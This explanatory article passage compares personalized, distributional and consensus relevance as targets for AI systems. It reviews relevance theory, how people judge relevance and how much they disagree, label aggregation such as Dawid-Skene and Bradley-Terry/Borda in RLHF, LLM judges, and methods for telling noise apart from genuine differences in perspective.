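# Personalized versus consensus relevance as the target for AI systems

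## What relevance is and whose judgement a system could follow

Relevance is the bearing that a piece of information has on a question, task or problem. Information retrieval, the field that builds and tests search systems, has used it to evaluate those systems since the 1950s. Saracevic (2007) dates its full recognition to 1955, when Allen Kent and colleagues proposed scoring a system by how much of the relevant material it finds and how much of what it finds is relevant. Both scores depend on someone judging which documents are relevant, and people disagree about that. Two people can type the same words and want different things. A search engine, or an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), therefore has to follow someone's judgement: the user's own, the spread of opinion in a wider group, or a single standard for everybody.

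A relevance judgement is a person's or a model's verdict on whether, or how much, an item matters to a request. In *Relevance*, a history covering about 160 papers, Mizzaro (1997) adds that the verdict is given at a certain point in time, since a document that is useless today may be useful next week. He also distinguishes four things: a person's problem, their idea (possibly wrong) of what information would solve it, the words they use to express that idea, and the formal query that they or the system may turn those words into. Information can be lost at each step, so a judge who sees only the query and a judge who knows the problem can reach different verdicts even if both are careful.

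### Where AI systems judge relevance

A search engine that ranks one page above another in effect judges the first more relevant, even if it only computes a score. An assistant that answers from documents judges relevance twice, first when it selects passages to read and again when it chooses which facts from them to include in the answer. Many assistants also have a user memory, which stores information about the user for later conversations, and they must select which of it to use. The fact that a user is vegetarian is relevant to a request for a dinner recipe but hardly relevant to a request for help with a spreadsheet.

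Large language models (LLMs) also judge relevance when researchers test other systems. An LLM judge gives verdicts on relevance or quality in place of people. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) describes how researchers put a search topic and a document into a prompt, and the model returns some indicator of relevance. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found the wider practice of LLM judging in virtually every language-processing task. Developers use such verdicts to train ranking systems as well as to compare them, so a judge's biases can end up in the product. For example, *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) cites two research groups who found that LLM judges tend to favour rankings that other LLMs produced.

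### Being on the topic and being of use

The oldest division in the literature is between relevance to a subject and relevance to a user. Brian Vickery drew it at a conference in 1958, and most later theories favor one side or the other.

William Cooper's "logical relevance" of 1971 is the most exact version of the subject view of relevance. C. J. van Rijsbergen's textbook chapter *Evaluation* sets out the definition for yes-or-no questions. Each question corresponds to two statements, *p* and not-*p*. For "Is hydrogen a halogen element?" these are "Hydrogen is a halogen element" and "Hydrogen is not a halogen element". A minimal premise set is a set of sentences in the system's store that logically implies one of the two statements and would stop implying it if any member were removed. A stored sentence is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and a document is relevant if it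 contains at least one relevant sentence. For example, a store might hold "Every halogen is in group 17", "Hydrogen is not in group 17" and "Helium is a noble gas". The first two are relevant because together they imply that hydrogen is not a halogen, and neither does so alone. The helium sentence is not relevant, because any set that implies an answer would still imply it without that sentence.

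Relevance here is a relation between a stored sentence and a question, and it doesn't depend on who is asking. A thousand-page chemistry handbook is relevant if a single line in it is, and a document stays relevant even if the reader finished it yesterday.

In *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness* (1973), Cooper argued that the user's own evaluation of how useful the output was to them, rather than logical relevance, would be a near-ideal measure if it could be quantified properly. He conceded that his method for quantifying it was impractical and offered compromises. Saracevic reports that Dagobert Soergel, another information scientist, later defined three nested concepts. An item is topically relevant if it can help to answer the question. It is pertinent if this user can also understand and use it, and it has utility if it also gives them something new. A specialist paper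 on a rare disease may be topically relevant for any patient who asks about the disease, but pertinent only for the few with medical training. It has no utility for those among them who have already read it.

*Beyond topicality* (1982) points out that whether a document informs the reader depends on the other documents, although whether it is on the topic does not. A second news report with the same facts as the first is just as much on the topic but much less worth reading. The article also calls topicality an "operationally necessary" condition for relevance as the requester judges it. That holds up as a rule of thumb for a system that has to start its search somewhere, but it is too strong as a claim about relevance in general. Patrick Wilson, a philosopher who became a librarian, found a paper on misleading metaphors in linguistics enormously useful for problems in information science,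 and no subject index would have led him to it.

### Relevance to a particular person

Wilson's own theory, published in 1973 as "situational relevance", starts from the person. According to White's *Patrick Wilson*, a person has concerns, which are matters that could stand in one of several ways and where the person cares which. Each concern raises questions about how things stand now, each with a set of possible answers that the person can at least partly rank by preference. An answer from the set is directly relevant if it makes one of the person's beliefs about these matters more or less probable. Information from outside the set is indirectly relevant if it supports an inference that does the same.

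White adapts Wilson's example of a bank account. Someone believes that their balance is at least $150 and prefers that to any lower figure. A statement that the balance is at least $150 is directly relevant. News that their cheque for $175 has just bounced is indirectly relevant, because it makes the belief much less likely to be true. Cooper's logic of strict implication could not account for the bounced cheque, which doesn't prove anything about the balance by itself, so Wilson added probability. More importantly, Wilson made relevance depend on a person's preferences. He therefore distinguished concerns from mere interests. For example, a film fan may enjoy hearing about a new collection of old thrillers even though it doesn't affect anything they care about.

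Wilson also sketched a system to go with the theory. It would supply information instead of reading lists, select it by its bearing on the person's concerns, allow for what the person already knew, and reword things until they made sense. People now hope for much the same from an assistant with a memory. Wilson noted that such a system could mislead its user, as any tutor can.

A second theory of relevance to an individual came from the study of conversation. In *Relevance Theory*, Wilson and Sperber (2004) say that an input is more relevant to someone the more worthwhile difference it makes to their picture of the world, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. In their example, Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken, rings her host to ask about dinner. He could truthfully say that he is serving meat, that he is serving chicken, or that either he is serving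 chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46. The second reply is more relevant than the first because it tells her everything the first does and more. It is also more relevant than the third, which is logically equivalent but requires her to do a sum. A guest who eats everything would get little from any of the three replies.

Saracevic wrote that, two decades after relevance theory first appeared, nobody had tested it and its supporters argued from invented dialogues. He also reported the criticism that it leaves out human motives, which Patrick Wilson's account puts first. These objections weaken the case for relevance theory as a proven account of the mind, but they matter less for the narrower claim needed here, that the same sentence can matter a great deal to one person and hardly at all to another.

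### Writing a judgement down

Back in 1975 Saracevic had noticed that nearly all definitions of relevance fill in one template: relevance is some measure of some relation between an item and a request, as determined by somebody. The theories above differ mostly over that last slot. To keep it in view, write a judgement as

*r*(*u*, *q*, *d*)

for the verdict of user *u* on item *d* in answer to request *q*. With yes-or-no verdicts, *r* is 1 or 0; with grades or scores it can take more values. Cooper's logical relevance has no use for *u* and would be simply *r*(*q*, *d*). The notation leaves out the time of the verdict and whatever the user has already read, though both can change it.

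A relevance judgement is first-party when the person who made the request gives it, and third-party when someone else judges on that person's behalf. A third-party judgement is an estimate of *r*(*u*, *q*, *d*) by someone who can see *q* and *d* but usually knows little about *u*. Rahmani, Yilmaz and colleagues (2024) write in *LLMJudge* that a relevance label indicates whether a document is useful "for a specific search and user", and that typical experiments take their labels from third parties because collecting judgements on a large scale is expensive.

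Using third-party labels in place of searchers' own judgements introduces errors. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) describes a person who types a request to reach a particular website. Third-party labels do not reward a system for returning that site. Collecting more labels from the same source would not help, because the labellers systematically misunderstand what searchers want, so their errors do not average out. The paper's remedy was to collect a fairly small set of judgements from real searchers and choose the LLM prompt whose output matched them best. The resulting LLM judge, though still a third party, agreed with searchers better than human third parties did.

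### Three targets

Suppose now that *r*(*u*, *q*, *d*) differs from user to user. A system's designers can aim at three different things.

The consensus target combines many people's judgements into one standard for everyone, for instance by majority vote or averaging, so relevance depends only on *q* and *d*. In the early 1970s D. J. Foskett held that relevance was a public matter for a field to settle by general agreement, and he called what suits one user's need "pertinence". Test collections, the sets of documents and questions on which researchers compare search systems, followed the public idea and often relied on panels of experts. Van Rijsbergen granted in *Evaluation* that users may differ, but thought the differences too small to invalidate such experiments. Even if he was right, his argument only defends using these judgements to compare systems, and the document a panel prefers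 may still not suit a particular user.

The distributional target records, for each possible verdict *v*, the fraction of people *u* in a stated population *P* for whom *r*(*u*, *q*, *d*) = *v*. The population has to be stated because judgements of the results for "mercury" will be distributed differently among chemists than among schoolchildren. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, discuss related aims under the name "pluralism".

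The individual target is *r*(*u*, *q*, *d*) for the particular *u* whom the system is serving.

Reducing the full distribution of judgements to a majority verdict loses the size of the minority. Even with the full distribution, a system needs evidence about the current user to determine which group that user belongs to.

Suppose, as a running example, that ten people type the same short request. Six want answer A, three want B and one wants C, and each is satisfied only by the answer they want. They may differ because the words have three meanings, or because they understand the request alike but have different tastes. The consensus answer is A, which satisfies six of the ten when there is room for only one answer. The distributional target keeps the full split of six, three and one. The individual target for someone who wants B is B, however many others want A.

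### What a user would judge relevant if they knew more

So far, the user has decided what is relevant. Don Swanson wrote in 1986 that "the requester is the final arbiter", and Cooper's measure of utility rests on the same idea. This is a problem when the user is mistaken. For example, a man who assumes his chest pain is heartburn and asks for remedies will judge a page about antacids relevant and may skip one about the signs of a heart attack. If the cause is in fact his heart, he needs the page he skipped.

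Both theories of relevance to a person allow for this. White explains that for Patrick Wilson, the link between information and a concern is logical, not psychological, so the bounced cheque bears on the customer's concern even if the customer ignores the bank's alerts. Wilson and Sperber count only worthwhile effects, and a false conclusion is not worthwhile. Sperber and Wilson (2010) write in *Précis of Relevance* that attention turns toward information that "seems relevant", and a persuasive falsehood can seem relevant.

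An informed judgement, written *r*\*(*u*, *q*, *d*), is what the user would find relevant if they knew the facts that bear on their request. It differs from an expert's opinion because it depends on the user, *u*, and their preferences. Mary's informed judgement about the menu, for example, still depends on her allergy. Patrick Wilson similarly defines need by saying that people need a piece of information if, without it, they would make a decision that is worse from their own point of view.

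Soergel, in *Is User Satisfaction a Hobgoblin?*, used a similar idea to argue against Cooper. He argued that a search should improve how well the user performs the task, and that satisfaction is a poor guide to this. The two measures differ most clearly over recall, the share of the relevant material that a search finds. Cooper saw no meaning in recall by itself. Soergel replied that it is unimportant or even harmful in many searches but vital in others. For example, someone checking whether an invention is new may be satisfied with five documents and never learn of a sixth that describes the same invention.

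Cooper's side keeps one solid advantage, which is that researchers can collect a user's actual verdict. Nobody can observe an informed judgement directly, and someone has to decide which facts bear on the request. A system that is wrong about those facts, or too sure of them, could overrule a user who was right. Sometimes evidence emerges later, after the task succeeds or fails or the user learns more and changes their mind, but often it never does.

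*r* and *r*\* can differ for groups as well as for single users. If most of a population shares a mistake, a majority vote will reproduce it, and so will an accurate record of how judgements are distributed. One of the six people who want A might ask for B after learning one more fact.

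## Collecting relevance judgements and combining them into one standard

To create a single standard of relevance, researchers choose judges, write instructions, collect verdicts, measure their agreement and combine them into one label per item. In *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues (2026) did this for a test collection of 14,469 legal documents from Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts.

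The researchers took 46 queries from the most frequent searches on the court's own system and reworded some of them. Nobody could judge every document for every query, so they ran three search systems and chose 20 candidates per query, mostly from the results. This is known as pooling. Four of the court's auditors then graded the candidates as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant. The instructions defined the grades but left each auditor to decide what a query meant. After about a month's work and the removal of private documents, the collection held 3,048 judgements of 812 query-document pairs.

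Sakai, Tao and Zeng (2022), in *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation*, used less expert judges on a larger scale. They hired 24 computer science students to label 32,375 pairs of queries and web pages, with eight labels for each pair, and based their pay on an estimate of 20 seconds per page. A page was highly relevant if it was "likely" that the user with the stated need would find it relevant, and relevant if it was "possible". The students were therefore predicting the verdict of another person, who was partly imaginary because the queries came from search logs but the organisers wrote the descriptions of what the user wanted afterwards, to fit the queries.

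The order in which students saw the pages also affected their labels. For half the labels, students first saw the pages that many search systems had ranked highly, and they tended to favour those pages more than students who saw the same pages in random order did.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement between two judges is the share of items they label the same. It can mislead, because judges agree on some items by chance. If two judges each mark 10 documents out of 100 as relevant at random, they will agree on about 82, and nearly all of those will be documents that neither marked.

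Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose that two judges label 100 documents:

| | Judge 2: relevant | Judge 2: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1: relevant | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Judge 1: not relevant | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 30 + 40 = 70 documents, so observed agreement is 0.70. Judge 1 marks 40% as relevant and Judge 2 marks 50%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say "relevant" for 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 of the documents and both would say "not relevant" for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, which makes chance agreement 0.50. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

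κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". With graded labels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, in which a gap of two grades can count four times as much as a gap of one. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of judges, even if some of them skip items. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

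A low score on any of these measures may mean that the judges were careless or that they wanted different things. Telling which requires further evidence, for example from asking the same person twice.

### How much judges disagree

The Brazilian auditors all worked for the same institution and knew the documents well, but everyone who judged a pair gave it the same grade in only 54% of cases. In another 28% the grades differed by one step, and in 18% one auditor called the document relevant and another irrelevant. Weighted kappas between any two auditors ranged from 0.55 to 0.73.

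Most of the auditors' agreement was about what to reject, since they unanimously judged 45% of all pairs "irrelevant". Of the 306 documents that at least one auditor gave the top grade, 66, or about a fifth, got it from every auditor. So the auditors disagreed most about the documents that a search system should rank first.

Fernandes and colleagues attribute part of this to reasonable differences in interpretation. One query, for example, was *regimento interno*, or "rules of procedure". The court and its training institute each have such rules, and later acts have amended both sets. One auditor could accept any of these documents, while another could insist on the court's own rules and grade the amendments lower.

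The students agreed less than the auditors. Alpha for the whole web search set was 0.425, and it stayed between 0.417 and 0.432 whichever student was left out, so no single careless judge caused the low agreement. When Sakai and colleagues calculated alpha separately for each query, the average was 0.288. The overall figure is probably higher because it also reflects the students' agreement that some queries have many more relevant pages than others. A search engine has to order the pages for one query, so the per-query average better matches its task.

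### Judging one's own queries

All these judges were third parties. *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013) examined what difference that makes. Paid assessors picked queries they had typed for personal reasons from their own Google histories, which produced 23,530 queries with known owners. In each of six experiments, the researchers assigned a query to its owner and five other assessors, without telling anyone whose it was. The assessors saw two sets of ten results side by side and chose the set they would prefer as the user.

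Five of the experiments were designed so that one set of results was better on average. For example, both sets might start with Google's top result, but one continued with results 12 to 20 and the other with results 42 to 50. Owners preferred the better set more strongly than non-owners did in all five, and the difference was statistically significant in three. Using owners also reduced the number of judges needed to detect a difference, by between 0% and 44% across the five experiments. For example, detecting the harm from dropping the third word of a long query would take 24 owners or 43 non-owners.

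The sixth experiment tested a real change that Google was considering. Non-owners disliked it, while owners were about neutral, which matched how it performed with live users. This is suggestive, but Google did not disclose what the change was.

The "correct" answer in the first five experiments came from Google's ranking, which was meant to suit searchers in general. The results therefore show that people recognise general quality better when they know what they were looking for, but they don't measure how much two owners of the same query would differ in the results they want. Chouldechova and Mease expected a larger gap for personalized results, perhaps large enough to make non-owners' judgements useless in many experiments, but they did not test this.

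First-party judgements are also harder to get. Researchers usually cannot trace the people behind the queries in a search log, and volunteers drop out of long studies. Volunteers choose which queries to share, and the queries they shared in this study had about half as many spelling errors as ordinary Google queries.

### Why rankings of systems survive a change of judges

If judges disagree this much, a different judge might have changed which search engine scored best. This mattered for the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), because TREC usually has one assessor per topic. Voorhees (2000) tested for this effect in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* by swapping the judges.

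For each of 48 topics, NIST had three independent sets of judgements, one from the topic's main assessor and two from other assessors. Voorhees chose one of the three sets for each topic, scored all the competing systems against them, and repeated this with many different combinations. She then compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of systems that appear in the same order in two rankings, minus the number that appear in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

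NIST reported a mean tau of 0.938, so only about 3% of pairs changed places. Yet the assessors disagreed a great deal about individual documents. Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, quote Voorhees's estimate that 65% precision at 65% recall was a practical upper limit for search systems, because people agreed only to that extent.

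The two findings are compatible because systems are ranked by their average scores. A strict assessor lowers every system's score. An unusual judgement may help one system on one topic, and another may help a rival on the next, but these effects largely cancel out over 48 topics.

Judges for modern collections often get queries without any description of what the user wanted, and they use four grades instead of two. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues repeated Voorhees's experiment under these conditions in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025). Eight academics re-judged documents for the 43 queries of a popular 2019 collection. Kappa between the new judges and the original ones was only 0.11 to 0.19 on four grades, and about 0.3 when the grades were reduced to two. The system rankings still matched well, with an average tau of 0.88 to 0.90.

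However, some systems moved a lot. Rankers built on LLMs, or trained to copy them, were the least stable. For example, systems that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a keyword search fell significantly under the new judgements.

Parry and colleagues also ranked documents by the new judges' grades and scored those rankings against the original labels, as they would score a search engine. They used nDCG@10, which is higher when the highest-graded documents are near the top of the first ten results and has a maximum of 1. The human rankings reached about 0.81, and the best systems already scored 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored much higher than 0.81 might only have learned the original judges' opinions. A collection can therefore stop being a useful standard when researchers keep tuning systems to it.

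The stability also does not hold for every collection. When Fernandes and colleagues ranked 15 systems by each auditor's labels alone, two auditors' labels gave rankings close to the one from the averaged labels, with taus of 0.94 and 0.92 for nDCG@10. The tau for the other two was only 0.54, perhaps partly because they had each skipped around 90 pairs. Eight of the systems were also versions of the same keyword method, so small differences could reorder them. Voorhees's result is most reliable for a large set of queries and systems that differ clearly in quality.

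### From comparing systems to serving a user

This evidence supports using consensus labels to choose between search engines, but a person making one request does not benefit from errors cancelling out over 48 topics.

Using a consensus label can also lead to choosing the wrong system, even if the label is perfectly stable. In the example of the ten people with the same request, six want A. One system shows everybody A, and another shows each person the answer they want. If the consensus label says that A is correct, the first system scores ten out of ten and the second scores six. If the ten people judge for themselves, the scores are reversed.

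Swapping the judges in Voorhees's experiment could not have revealed this, because each system produced one ranking per topic regardless of who was asking. Voorhees's *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* distinguishes how good the document rankings are from how satisfied the user is. Laboratory tests measure ranking quality by reducing relevance to similarity of topic, which makes them cheaper than tests of user satisfaction and better at diagnosing faults.

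### Combining labels

The simplest way to get one label from several judges is majority vote. NIST's *Judgment Sets (“Qrels”)* lists four options: a final ruling that settles disagreements, a strict majority, counting an item as correct if any judge does, and counting it only if all judges do. Requiring unanimity produces a short, safe list, while accepting any single vote keeps minority views but also mistakes. The choice may matter little for comparing systems. In a question-answering test, NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* gives a mean tau of 0.956 between system rankings based on single judges and those based on the final rulings.

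Researchers can average graded labels. Fernandes and colleagues scored the grades 0, 1 and 2, averaged them and rounded to a whole number. If two auditors give a document 0 and two give it 2, it gets a 1, or "partially relevant". This average may be a fair guess at how useful the document is across many users, but it does not match any of the four auditors' judgements.

Both methods count all judges equally. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a procedure that gives more weight to reliable judges, without needing to know in advance who they are. It assumes that each item has one true label, that each judge has fixed rates of error, and that judges err independently of one another. It then works as follows:

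1. Start with a guess at the true label of each item. If six judges out of ten call a document relevant, treat it as relevant with probability 0.6.
2. Using these guesses as the truth, estimate how common each label is and how often each judge gives each verdict when the true label is "relevant" and when it is "not relevant".
3. Work out new probabilities for each item. For each possible true label, multiply how common the label is by the chance that each judge would have given the verdict they gave, then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
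4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose that relevant and irrelevant documents are equally common, and that the procedure has estimated one judge to be right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. The first judge calls a document relevant and the other two call it irrelevant. If the document is relevant, the chance of these verdicts is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is irrelevant, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the document is relevant is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, even though most of the judges called it irrelevant.

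Dawid and Skene's procedure for combining labels is useful when the disagreement comes from mistakes. *Mix and Match* (2018) compared labels from online crowd workers with those of NIST's assessors on two collections. Switching from majority vote to Dawid and Skene's procedure raised agreement with the assessors from 65% to 70% on one collection and from 80% to 81% on the other.

Assuming that each document has one true label gives misleading results when people really want different things. For example, a collection might contain equal numbers of beginners' guides and technical papers. Six judges call every guide relevant and every paper irrelevant, and four judges do the opposite. The procedure starts by giving each guide a 0.6 probability of being relevant, then estimates that the six are right 60% of the time and the four are right 40% of the time. Because the four now appear to be wrong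 more often than right, the procedure treats their rejection of a guide as evidence that the guide is relevant. After one round, the probability that a guide is relevant rises from 0.6 to 0.98, even though the judges differ only in taste.

### Combining comparisons

Developers of chatbots often ask people which of two answers is better instead of asking for grades. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The usual formula for fitting the scores is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers *a* to *b* is

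*P*(*a* over *b*) = e^*s*(*a*) / (e^*s*(*a*) + e^*s*(*b*))

where *s* is the score. It treats disagreement as random variation around one shared set of scores, much as Dawid and Skene's procedure treats it as error around one true label.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when judges differ and a reward model cannot see who is judging, the model's scores rank answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a judge prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model that can give each answer any score, so real reward models follow the rule only approximately.

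*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that when the scores fit as well as possible, the answers with the highest actual win rates have the highest scores. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual one, because if the prediction were too low, raising the answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so at the best fit it also means a higher actual one.

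Win rates leave out how much people care. Suppose that 100 judges rate two answers from 0 to 1:

| | Rating of A | Rating of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 judges | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| 40 judges | 0 | 1 | B |
| Mean of all 100 | 0.36 | 0.70 | |

A wins the comparisons by 60 to 40, so a reward model trained on them gives A the higher score. But B has a much higher mean rating, because the 60 people who prefer A lose only 0.1 each if they get B, while the 40 who prefer B lose everything if they get A. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to the ratings by least squares would recover the means.

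They describe a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from well-off families. Most of them prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US scheme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, but the students who need the grant may not learn how they could afford college.

Ratings are hard to combine because judges may use the scale differently. The 40 judges in the table might use the ends of the scale for everything, in which case their 0 and 1 express no stronger feeling than the others' 0.5 and 0.6. Using the mean therefore requires some reason to think that the judges used the scale in the same way. Comparisons avoid this problem by discarding the strength of preference.

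With three or more answers, the result also depends on which alternatives the judges compare. Suppose six people rank A first, B second and C last, and four people rank B first, C second and A last. A beats both rivals by six to four, so its average win rate is 0.6. B's win rate is 0.4 against A and 1.0 against C, so its average is 0.7 and it gets the highest score. Without C, A would have won. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count, which has this property, can fail to select an answer that beats every other one head to head.

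The six could also put A first by lying. If they claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 0.4 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that judges have this kind of incentive to lie whenever developers pool judges' comparisons.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, and A comes first again. The Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Critics say this rewards blandness. Developers who choose how to process the comparisons are therefore also choosing what kind of consensus to build, perhaps without realising it.

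### What LLM judges learn to match

Developers of an LLM judge also need a standard, whether they train it on human labels, use the labels to choose a prompt or only check its judgements against them. In the Bing study described in the first section, Paul Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft used searchers' own judgements, but most later work has used third-party labels.

The change is visible in *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024), the best-known public copy of the Bing judge, built with GPT-4o because the original study had released no software. Its prompt gives the model a query and a passage and tells it to measure how well the passage matches "a likely intent of the query". The prompt has no field for information about the person asking. The researchers tested the judge on five years of TREC data against the labels of NIST's assessors. Kappa for the labels was 0.31 to 0.37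 on four grades and 0.42 to 0.50 on two, while tau between the system rankings was 0.87 to 0.94. LLM judges, like Voorhees's human assessors, therefore show modest agreement on documents and close agreement on systems.

Other LLM judges have done no better on individual documents. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, describe a trial in which seven research groups labelled the same documents with their own prompts and tools, and none reached a kappa above 0.45 with the human labels. They also report that LLMs tend to be more lenient than people, and that adding a query's words to a document can make some models call it relevant.

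Fernandes and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 on the Brazilian collection in February 2026. The models agreed with the auditors less (kappas of 0.32 to 0.53) than the auditors agreed with each other (0.55 to 0.73). When the models had to explain each verdict before giving it, their system rankings by nDCG@10 matched the ranking from the averaged labels with taus of 0.90 to 0.92, far better than the two auditors who had scored 0.54. Taus were lower for precision and recall over the first ten results, between 0.77 and 0.87 across all models and prompts.

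So for some purposes an LLM can stand in for the average of four experts better than one of the experts can, which makes it a good judge of a consensus target. But the two auditors may still be right about which documents they would need in their own work. Even a model that matched the average perfectly would not show which documents those are, so judging personalized answers requires a test against the users themselves.

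Using several models does not restore the missing variety either. In the Brazilian study, kappas among the LLM judges ranged from 0.63 to 0.91, so they agreed with one another more than with any of the auditors. A panel of such models would have shown much less disagreement than the four people did.

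## Telling noise, ambiguity and differing perspectives apart

Suppose many judges compare two answers to the same request, and half choose the first. This split could arise in three ways, each calling for a different response. The judges might all be wavering, so that each could choose differently on another day. Researchers can then collect more verdicts and average them. The judges might instead belong to two groups with settled and opposite tastes, in which case a system should give different people different answers. Or they might have no preference and pick one only because the form requires it, in which case either answer will do.

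### Causes of disagreement

For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labels and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling teams. They distinguish five sources of labelling problems, which the table applies to relevance judging.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
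| Error | The judge does not follow the instructions | A tired judge reads only the title of a page | Retrain or remove judges |
| Ambiguity | The instructions leave out something needed | Nobody has said whether an outdated page can count as relevant | Improve the instructions |
| Impossibility | The material itself leaves out something needed | The request is just "mercury" | Reprocess or remove the material |
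| Subjectivity | The verdict depends on values, opinions or beliefs | Judges differ on whether a film review is worth reading | Improve the instructions or categories |
| Identity | The judge is the wrong kind of judge | An LLM states which answer people would enjoy more | Remove those judges |

An ambiguous request falls under "impossibility" here, because the request is part of the material. The remedy for subjectivity makes sense only for a team that wants one shared label. A team building a separate target for each person doesn't need to fix a disagreement between two people who like different film reviews.

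Using the wrong remedy for disagreement can be unfair as well as useless. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay many workers. However careful they are, workers can't settle a question that doesn't give them enough information to answer it.

Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, sort the causes of annotator disagreement by whether they arise in the data, the task or the annotator. They also separate systematic variation, which a model can learn because it recurs, from random variation, which it can't. The causes interact, since the same text can be clear under one set of labels and ambiguous under another. Researchers can use all these lists to think of possible causes, but not to tell which one produced a given disagreement.

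### What forced choices leave out

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly how much a set of A-or-B verdicts can reveal. They assume that each judge has stable tendencies. On any occasion a judge prefers A, prefers B or has no strict preference, which covers ties, refusals and answers that the judge cannot compare. For each judge, let *a* be the chance of having no strict preference, and let *m* be the chance of preferring A minus the chance of preferring B. A judge who always prefers A has *m* = 1, and one who always prefers B has *m* = −1. Three numbers then describe the whole group:

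- μ, the average of *m*, is the overall lean towards A or B.
- τ, the variance of *m* between judges, is persistent disagreement.
- α, the average of *a*, is how often judges have no strict preference.

In an anonymous forced choice, each judge must pick A or B, and nobody can link two verdicts to the same person. The model assumes that a judge without a preference tosses a fair coin. The coin adds equally to both sides, so a judge picks A with probability (1 + *m*)/2, and averaging over judges gives

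share choosing A = (1 + μ) / 2

Neither τ nor α appears in this formula. The three explanations of a 50-50 split therefore predict identical data:

| Judges | μ | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each prefers A half the time and B half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody prefers either | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Many mixtures of these would also fit. Saravanan and colleagues prove that, for a given μ, the possible values of α and τ are exactly those where α is at most 1 − |μ| and τ is at most 1 − α − μ². A judge who lacks a preference with probability *a* has one with probability 1 − *a*, so |*m*| ≤ 1 − *a*. Averaging this over judges gives the first limit. For the second, *m*² is never larger than |*m*|, so the average of *m*², which equals τ + μ², is at most 1 − α. To show that every value inside the limits is possible, they mix two groups of judges.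 In the first, all judges are identical, so τ is 0. In the second, each judge always prefers A, always prefers B or never has a preference, so τ is as large as it can be. Mixing the groups in different proportions gives every value of τ in between.

For example, if 70% choose A, then μ = 0.4. Persistent disagreement could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84, and up to 60% of the verdicts could be coin tosses. Collecting more verdicts of the same kind would estimate the 70% more precisely but would not narrow these ranges. When two explanations predict the same data, any test for telling them apart must be wrong at least half the time when one of them is true.

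It is optimistic to assume that judges with no preference choose as if by tossing a fair coin. Suppose that 40% of judges have no preference and always tick whichever answer comes first, while the rest split evenly between A and B. If A is always first, it wins by 70 to 30, although as many judges prefer B as prefer A. In that case, forced choices do not reveal even the average preference.

### Asking the same judge twice

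Saravanan and colleagues prove that two additions to the data are enough to recover all three numbers. The first is to ask some judges the same question again. To see why this works, score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and multiply the scores of two verdicts. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree, so

share of pairs that disagree = (1 − average product) / 2

For two different judges the average product is μ². For two verdicts from one judge it is that judge's *m*², because the model treats the two occasions as independent, and the average of *m*² over all judges is μ² + τ. So different judges disagree (1 − μ²)/2 of the time, and a judge disagrees with their own earlier verdict (1 − μ² − τ)/2 of the time. Subtracting one from the other leaves τ/2, which means that

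persistent disagreement = 2 × (disagreement between judges − disagreement within a judge)

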